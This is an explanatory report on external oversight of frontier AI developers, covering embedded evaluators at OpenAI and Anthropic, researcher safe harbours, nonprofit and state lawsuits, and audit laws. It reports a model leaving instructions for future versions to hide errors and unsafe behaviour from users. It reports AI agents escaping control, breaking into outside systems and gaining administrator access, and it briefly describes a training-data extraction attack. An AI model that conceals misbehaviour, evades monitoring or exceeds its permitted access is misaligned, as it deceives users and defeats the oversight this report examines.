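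Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. One reason to worry, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, is that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

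Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints (copies saved during training), along with relevant training data, test results, records of changes to the training, and behaviour that monitors have flagged. It can run its own tests on the checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so it would probably have to negotiate to investigate a serious problem outside them.

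METR intends to carry out two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. The second will be another test of OpenAI's monitoring, on which METR and OpenAI had reached only a preliminary agreement.

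Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. They will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what they learn. Zvi reasonably thinks this looks a lot like contract work. But the engineers running the training will hear from Goodfire directly, so Goodfire may affect more of OpenAI's everyday decisions than the groups that write public reports do.

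Transluce is a research lab that, like Apollo and METR, evaluates models for safety risks. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can use only the models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved in advance, and can speak only to approved researchers. The sources consulted do not describe its precise task.

### The terms compared

The table covers the three arrangements with the most available detail. "Not found" means that the press coverage and quoted announcements used for the comparison don't mention a term, though the contracts may still cover it.

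| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Not found | Four months; start date not found | Not found |
| Systems and documents | Internal tools roughly on a par with those of risk assessment staff | Selected models, code, data and records relevant to four claims | Checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records from one training run |
| Choice of questions | METR controls its methods and criteria | Four agreed claims | METR sets priorities within the run |
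| Contact with employees | As with a colleague, except on three subjects | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not found |
| Approval of evaluators | Anthropic chose METR; approval of individuals not found | OpenAI chose Apollo; approval of individuals not found | OpenAI chose METR; approval of individuals not found |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with methods, conclusions and limitations | Allowed after redaction |
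| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Confidential information; right to discuss redactions not found |
| Attestation | Not found | Required for information from employees unless Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI has a process; details not found |
| Dispute resolution | METR can object publicly; no independent referee found | Apollo can disclose a refusal to attest; no independent referee found | Not found |
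| Conflicts of interest | No payment; companies have given METR access and tokens | Payment not found | No payment; companies have given METR access and tokens |
| Influence over release | None found | None found | None found |

Mother Jones reports that "in many cases" OpenAI can approve each member of a research team, but does not name the groups affected. For Transluce and Goodfire, no information was found on the duration, the rules on attestation or any way of settling disputes. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

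### One finding, two routes to publication

Suppose managers stop monitoring a training run for nine days because the monitoring is slowing it down. An engineer thinks this was reckless and wants to tell the evaluators.

If she works at Anthropic, she can talk to someone from METR, since monitoring is not one of the three excluded subjects. METR can then use its own access to look for the logs, and if they support her story, it can write up the finding. Anthropic may require METR to remove a customer's name or a detail about architecture, but not the nine days, unless they fit one of the categories. If METR thinks the company has stretched a category, it can say so publicly. If there are no logs, METR has to decide how far to rely on the engineer's word, because the known terms don't include a rule about attestation.

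An evaluator at OpenAI may not be on the list of people Apollo can speak to. She can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. She might reasonably fear that her managers would find out, and she may decide to say nothing so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

If OpenAI lets the conversation go ahead, Apollo must decide whether the problem falls within its four claims. It probably does, since nobody can detect subversion with the monitor turned off. But Apollo learned of it from an employee, so it cannot publish the finding unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo could ask for the logs. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely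 because it is unfavourable.

If Apollo had the logs, it could publish its conclusion, though OpenAI could still ask it to leave out the logs themselves as confidential. Without logs or an attestation, Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that the report had a gap but might not learn that it was nine days without monitoring.

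The attestation rule is defensible because employees misremember things, some have grudges, and a formal statement is better evidence than a casual remark. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal also makes it awkward for OpenAI to refuse. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm an accusation against itself, and the known terms don't name anyone Apollo could appeal to.

The training run might well be over before either report appeared. METR's route would inform the public better, but it would not necessarily make the company turn the monitor back on.

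### Narrow scope, approved contacts and small teams

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said outsiders need these interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

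Slack is valuable to evaluators because people write there without preparing an answer for them. It also contains personal matters and plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has good reason not to open all of it. It could open selected channels, such as those where staff discuss monitoring and incidents.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads assurance at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

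No settled standard exists, as Anthropic acknowledges for access, reporting and funding, but OpenAI had two recent models it could have copied. METR had published its proposal a month before OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic had already granted broader access. OpenAI's promise to go further is easier to accept because its programme has only begun, but it will be hard to judge until there is a second phase with published terms.

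Security is a better argument for restricting evaluators, who are also targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The risk justifies company laptops and limits on what evaluators can take away. It is a weaker reason for restricting which employees they can meet, since OpenAI could instead forbid certain subjects, as Anthropic does.

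Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed the previous month, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Zvi welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it and the assessors are credible, but he says it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, more demanding pledge.

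Critics also think the teams are too small, a criticism that applies to Anthropic at least as much as to OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while trying to design their own tests. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement of this access the best news he had seen all week. Six people with good access will probably find real problems and miss many others, so the two views are compatible.

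A larger team would need money and qualified people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators lack a viable business model (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR is better placed than most, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it has to spread that money across many projects, and because it refuses payment from developers, it cannot charge them for more staff.

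### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. The comparison works well for the daily routine, because a resident examiner gets to know the staff, sees problems develop and can ask follow-up questions. Someone who visits for a week with a list of documents mostly sees what the bank has prepared.

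The comparison with bank examiners is much weaker when it comes to authority. American bank examiners act for a public agency with a legal right to inspect the bank's affairs, and the bank cannot exclude them for asking questions it dislikes. The agency can also order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, even one that breaks no specific law. METR is at Anthropic by agreement. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the public, but it cannot order anyone to do anything.

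Krell draws a different contrast, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate, and decades of established procedure. Rotation matters because people who spend years among the same colleagues may start to see things their way. METR's staff could face that pressure too, and the known terms do not mention rotation.

METR can publish its findings more freely than a bank examiner can. Bank regulators keep most examination findings confidential, partly because bad news about a bank can start a run on it. METR needs to publish because publicity is the main pressure it can apply. A public AI inspector with the power to give orders would depend less on publicity, so it could keep more of its findings confidential.

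### Reports published since October

By 23 November METR had published four reports on Anthropic or OpenAI since the embedded team was announced, and none appears to have come from that team. On 20 October it reviewed the section of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Two days later it published the summary of the OpenAI pilot. On 5 November it released two reports on Anthropic, according to Boston 25 News. One analysed how fast the company's internal capabilities were growing, and the other reviewed the August risk report's section on automated research and development.

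METR analyzed the pace of development using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. The data included test scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI itself. In its review of the August risk report, METR compared the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News.

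Anthropic let METR publish this finding, though it was uncomfortable for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis and new steps to strengthen safety and security. He did not say that Anthropic would slow down because of the findings.

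McCandlish also admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. The company did not want to reveal what was causing the acceleration, because the information was commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. METR said the redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates.

According to McCandlish, this work was separate from the embedded programme and began well before it. If the October terms had applied, Anthropic could have redacted only material in the narrow categories. Facts about architecture might have qualified. General facts about how staff use AI for research are not obviously customer data, legal advice or architecture, though the published list of categories may be incomplete. If the embedded team's first report contains as many redactions as METR's November analysis, the categories are probably not very narrow.

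By early October METR was investigating the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems. Another report on these tests may further test Anthropic's openness. METR had investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI under much more restrictive terms.

### Other developers

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, NPR reports. The accord's pledge to use an independent auditor or evaluator is weaker than Altman's or Amodei's promise, because a company might keep the pledge by hiring a firm to read its policies and interview a few managers.

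Google and Meta took part in METR's risk assessment in the spring. METR designed the assessment to examine whole companies, not individual models, and to run periodically whether or not a release was imminent. If METR repeats it, the public may get a rough comparison between companies with embedded evaluators and those without. xAI has also given METR access to models and tokens for its research, though this is much less than giving METR's staff desks and laptops.

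## Critics without an invitation: independent researchers, campaign groups and lawsuits

Critics who have no agreement with a developer can publish without its approval, but the developer doesn't owe them documents or interviews, or usually even a reply. Some test models through ordinary accounts. Others have petitioned officials with power over OpenAI. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California judge to freeze the most advanced work at five companies.

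### Testing through an ordinary account

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it for that help. Her messages look much like a fraudster's to the company, and the company's terms of service usually forbid both. If the company closes her account halfway through a study, she may be unable to finish the work or repeat it.

Reid Southen, a film illustrator, showed in late 2023 that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later wrote that Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results, and again after he opened a new account. Midjourney is not a frontier developer, but any company that runs its model as an online service can ban users who report problems with it.

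Lawsuits are a less likely danger but a more expensive one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers, and it is unclear whether tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards could count as unauthorised access. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover testing for bias or deception.

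Researchers also asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend one in 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms. If so, the companies could solve much of the problem themselves.

Nobody knows how much research these risks prevent. Companies rarely announce that they have closed a researcher's account, and studies that researchers abandon out of caution go unrecorded.

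### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues organised the 2024 safe-harbour letter. They wanted companies to protect researchers' accounts as well as promise not to sue, because that promise does little to help a researcher who has lost access.

A company can't take everyone's word that they are doing research. Longpre and his colleagues suggested letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or giving people a proper appeal when they lose an account. Either way, the company would give up some control over who probes its models. But a safe harbour protects only those who follow its rules, so the company could still act against someone who used testing as cover for an attack.

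In 2025 a larger group, again including Longpre, proposed a system for reporting flaws. It would have a standard form, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared way of alerting every company whose model might have the same flaw. Software companies have used similar systems for years, but AI flaws fit them badly. In 2023, for example, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, a custom borrowed from computer security. The same kind of attack might work on another company's model, and a report to OpenAI alone would not warn that company.

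These proposals would give researchers protection and a channel to the company, but they would not require the company to delay anything. Researchers who rely on public access usually find flaws only after launch.

Five developers, though not Meta, made one of the broadest promises of this kind when they signed the safety chapter of the European Code of Practice. Several developers also make promises to people who report security vulnerabilities, and in 2024 OpenAI extended its promise to some academic research on model safety. Testers still have to check whether their experiments qualify, because a policy written for website bugs may not cover tests of whether a chatbot flatters or deceives its users.

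### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that control and turn the arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

Members of the public usually can't go to court over how a charity uses its assets, but state attorneys general can. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so the campaigners wrote to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathleen Jennings and Rob Bonta. The two could complicate or perhaps halt the plan, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025).

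The groups did not all want the same thing:

- Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had argued in an earlier letter that if OpenAI's nonprofit no longer served its public purpose, California should dissolve it and give the value of its assets to other charities.
- In April 2025 a coalition of labour and nonprofit groups, including the California Teamsters, asked Bonta to stop the conversion. They said OpenAI had failed to protect its charitable assets, as Bug's *Ne prelasku OpenAi-ja na profitni model* reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening the nonprofit, not selling it.
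- The same month, former OpenAI employees and outside experts published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control.
- In September, after OpenAI had revised its plan, Public Citizen (2025) asked them to reject a $100 billion stake for the nonprofit in the for-profit company.

$100 billion would make the nonprofit one of the richest charities in the world, but a conflict of interest may help explain Public Citizen's September request. A charity whose wealth depends on a company's share price has a reason to want that company to grow quickly, which could make it a poor judge of when to slow down.

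### What the campaign achieved

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped the most disputed part of its plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. The company said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

In September, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board that the company and its industry were not where they needed to be on safety. They cited a 16-year-old's suicide and a murder-suicide that news reports had linked to ChatGPT. They also reminded the board that they were reviewing the restructuring, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter*. Bonta told The San Francisco Standard, "We're interested in the outcome," and said he would leave the method to OpenAI.

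The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025, on several conditions. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general notice of important changes.

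The campaigners probably influenced the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, since OpenAI credited civic leaders. But their effect is hard to isolate. The attorneys general had reviewed the plan for months and had their own legal reasons to object. Elon Musk and Meta also opposed it, and the September letter drew on deaths that grieving families and reporters had made public. Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to reject the revised plan, but they didn't.

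More recently, Anthropic also made a partial concession to critics, over a draft federal bill it had circulated privately. The bill would have overridden much of the states' AI law. After the draft leaked, online criticism led Anthropic to say it would rewrite that part, but the company still decides what goes into its draft. According to Wiblin, the promised changes still would not let states halt a model.

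### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued to block the restructuring. During that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Most of these nonprofits were not parties to the lawsuit.

One was Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53 and had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the conversion. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home during dinner in August 2025, when SB 53 was before the legislature. According to Calvin, OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the case to intimidate its critics.

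Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that had investigated OpenAI's restructuring. He said OpenAI wanted to know about everyone the group had spoken to on the subject, including journalists and congressional offices. He said he would have answered no if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as an ordinary part of litigation. He said that several groups had sided with Musk soon after he sued, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

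Kwon's reason justifies some questions, because Encode had chosen to support one side in the case and a rival's secret funding of a campaign would be relevant. His reason is much weaker as grounds for demanding messages about pending legislation or a list of the journalists a group had spoken to. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not look good and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

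Calvin said Encode sent formal objections and OpenAI never replied. He added that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's conduct over evidence in the wider Musk case, but that criticism was not a ruling on the subpoenas to nonprofits. Neither he nor Johnston described a court order forcing his group to hand over documents. Even an unenforced subpoena takes up a small group's time and adds legal fees, and it may make sources less willing to talk.

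### The lawsuit against five companies

A campaign group can often do little more than publish an accusation. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties for such a breach, so the group could not sue under SB 53.

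On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court under a different law. The four were Public Citizen; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about the risks of advanced AI; and Irreplaceable Education Fund. The fund's founder, Phil Aroneanu, wants a freeze until the public has "a say and a stake" in AI's future, according to the nonprofits' press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

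Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads their legal team. Another of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had helped organise *Not For Private Gain*.

The nonprofits want the judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its current best. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research autonomously, according to Nagle in *Just the Docs*. The order would therefore cover training and internal deployment as well as public release.

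The nonprofits bring one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice that breaks another law can also count as unfair competition. The nonprofits say the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health, safety or property of a whole community. They also cite California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI and protecting computers from unauthorised access (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

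Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human control. They include the attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups also quote the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

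These are all allegations. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Meta declined to comment.

### How a private group gets standing

Before a judge considers whether frontier AI is a nuisance, the nonprofits must show that they are entitled to sue. Until 2004, almost anyone could bring a case under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by suing small businesses over trivial breaches and offering to settle. Voters responded by passing Proposition 64, which limits private lawsuits under the law to people who have "lost money or property" because of the practice they challenge.

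The California Supreme Court explained in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that a private plaintiff suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law must show an economic loss caused by the unfair practice. Fear of a future catastrophe isn't an economic loss, however reasonable the fear. A business whose servers were damaged by an AI agent would find it much easier to meet this test.

Advocacy groups rarely lose money in the ordinary way, because they don't buy the product or compete with its maker. They can instead rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an insurer's policy that discouraged doctors from referring patients outside its network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. The court held that this diverted staff time could count as lost money or property,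 because the association had paid for it and could have used it for something else.

Under that ruling, a group has to show four things:

1. It had a genuine mission before the dispute arose.
2. The company's practice threatened that mission.
3. The group spent money or staff time responding to the threat.
4. That spending was separate from the cost of suing or preparing to sue.

The last condition stops a group from creating its own injury by hiring a lawyer. The nonprofits say the danger from each company's models has made them divert resources from other planned work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their claim closely follows the Aetna ruling. At the start of the case, they mainly need to allege the spending in enough detail, but later they will have to prove it with records such as budgets and timesheets.

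If Heat Initiative had budgeted for a social media campaign but then moved two employees to write guidance for parents about AI agents, that would be a fairly good example of diverted spending. A group that exists to warn about advanced AI has a harder argument, because the companies can say it was doing work it had already planned. Each plaintiff's spending must also connect to the practices it wants the court to stop. For example, spending on guidance about current chatbots might not show a loss caused by training future models.

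The choice of a state court matters too, because California's courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in a case about abortion pills, that a group can't gain standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose something. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes an earlier federal suit that sought to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures.

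### What the judge would have to decide

Standing would get the nonprofits a hearing, but they could still lose. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were already cautious about lawsuits to prevent an AI catastrophe.

The incidents are decent evidence that developers have contained their agents badly, but weaker evidence for a freeze, because a judge could order better containment without forbidding the next model. The nonprofits answer that nobody has a reliable way to control these systems, so no lesser order would be enough. They would need expert evidence to support that claim, and the companies would bring their own experts.

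The executives' warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But a chief executive's guess about the future of AI doesn't establish that his company's next model would be a nuisance. Athrappully notes that California law also prevents a company from defending itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously, but the nonprofits still have to prove that the companies' practices are unlawful or unfair.

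The companies will probably argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. In August Mark Zuckerberg wrote that past technologies had also caused fear before spreading prosperity, and objected to the idea that safety requires an extreme concentration of power. OpenAI's leaders have made a related case for wide access, comparing AI safeguards to seat belts and better roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Governments made seat belts compulsory, so the comparison also gives the nonprofits' case some support.

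A judge may also doubt that a court should make this decision. California courts can decline to hear unfair competition claims that would require them to set complicated economic policy. The companies could point out that the legislature considered frontier AI in 2025 and chose transparency rules rather than a ban on stronger models.

A freeze would also be hard to supervise. The judge would need a test for "more capable", and a model that was better at coding but easier to control might fail it. The order would leave all other developers, including those abroad, free to continue.

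A complete freeze therefore seems unlikely. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could demand internal documents and question executives under oath. That would give them information that no uninvited critic has now, though the court might keep much of it confidential.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits sued, Bonta filed a case against OpenAI in the same court. He doesn't have to show that his office lost money or diverted staff, because the Unfair Competition Law authorises public prosecutors to sue on the public's behalf. He can also bring a public nuisance claim without the special injury that a private plaintiff normally needs.

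| | Four nonprofits | California's Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence | OpenAI |
| Claims | Unfair competition | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Loss the plaintiff must show | Its own money or property | None |
| Main order requested | Freeze on more capable systems | Monitoring and secure testing environments |
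| Money requested | None | Penalties, repayment and surrender of profits |

Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, and misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. The state also claims that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

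Bonta's office described the attack on Hugging Face as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. The figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, strengthened its safeguards, and published technical and independent reports. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point, since other companies' models have also reached real systems. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California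 Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and another company's failures would not excuse OpenAI's.

The Attorney General can also demand evidence before he sues. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI, but says he received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) repeats this complaint from the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A judge can now decide what OpenAI must hand over.

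Those documents could include the emails in which two employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring. If the emails are authentic and concern the relevant systems, Bonta could use them as evidence that the breach was foreseeable, even if the warnings changed nothing at the time.

California wants $2,500 in civil penalties from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities would owe $200,000. The state could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more to the company. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

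No court has ruled on the allegations. On the Sunday after he filed the lawsuit, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

Other states have asked for more. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

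A campaign group that persuades an attorney general to sue does not have to establish its own standing, but it gives up control of the case. Bonta has asked for safer testing at one company, and he could settle for less. The nonprofits can keep pressing for a freeze at all five companies if a judge accepts that diverting staff time gives them standing to sue.

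## Required audits and the power to stop a release

California sued OpenAI only after the company's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A law can instead require outside reviews on a schedule, before anything goes wrong. In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier developers, California set standards for auditors, and six technology companies promised President Trump to bring in an auditor or evaluator. Under all three, the developer still decides whether to release a model. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would let a judge stop a release, but critics think the government could rarely meet the bill's conditions.

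### Illinois requires an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows much of California's SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk and its $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

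From 1 January 2028, every large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, as in California, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has complied. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude Faculty, whose owner Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic. The Act also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a harsh auditor the following year.

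The auditor may see all the materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not mention tests on the model itself. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially followed the rules, explains any important departures, and assesses whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass fairly easily.

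The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. Legislators exempted any unredacted copy in the state's hands from public records requests, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain the full report by other means.

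A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. If a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the Act. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident, but officials have to review only the reports that developers send.

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is roughly what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every minute.

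The Act may still affect companies across the country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The audits will take longer to have an effect, since a developer that hires its first auditor late in 2028 may not have a report to publish until 2029.

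### California regulates the auditors

California legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about auditors. CIO Dive describes the laws as a framework for independent evaluation.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. A qualified organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on what the organisation finds. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any change in funding that affects its independence. Developers don't have to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes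 it as a voluntary framework.

Developers do have one legal incentive to use these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider the fact that the company had an audit that met the state's standards, though this doesn't settle the case. A careful developer might well pay for that evidence, but a careless one has less reason to, since a critical report could help the person suing.

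AB 1405 requires the agency to create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so safety tests like Apollo's would probably not count. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor gives its report to the company it audited. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it to the Attorney General.

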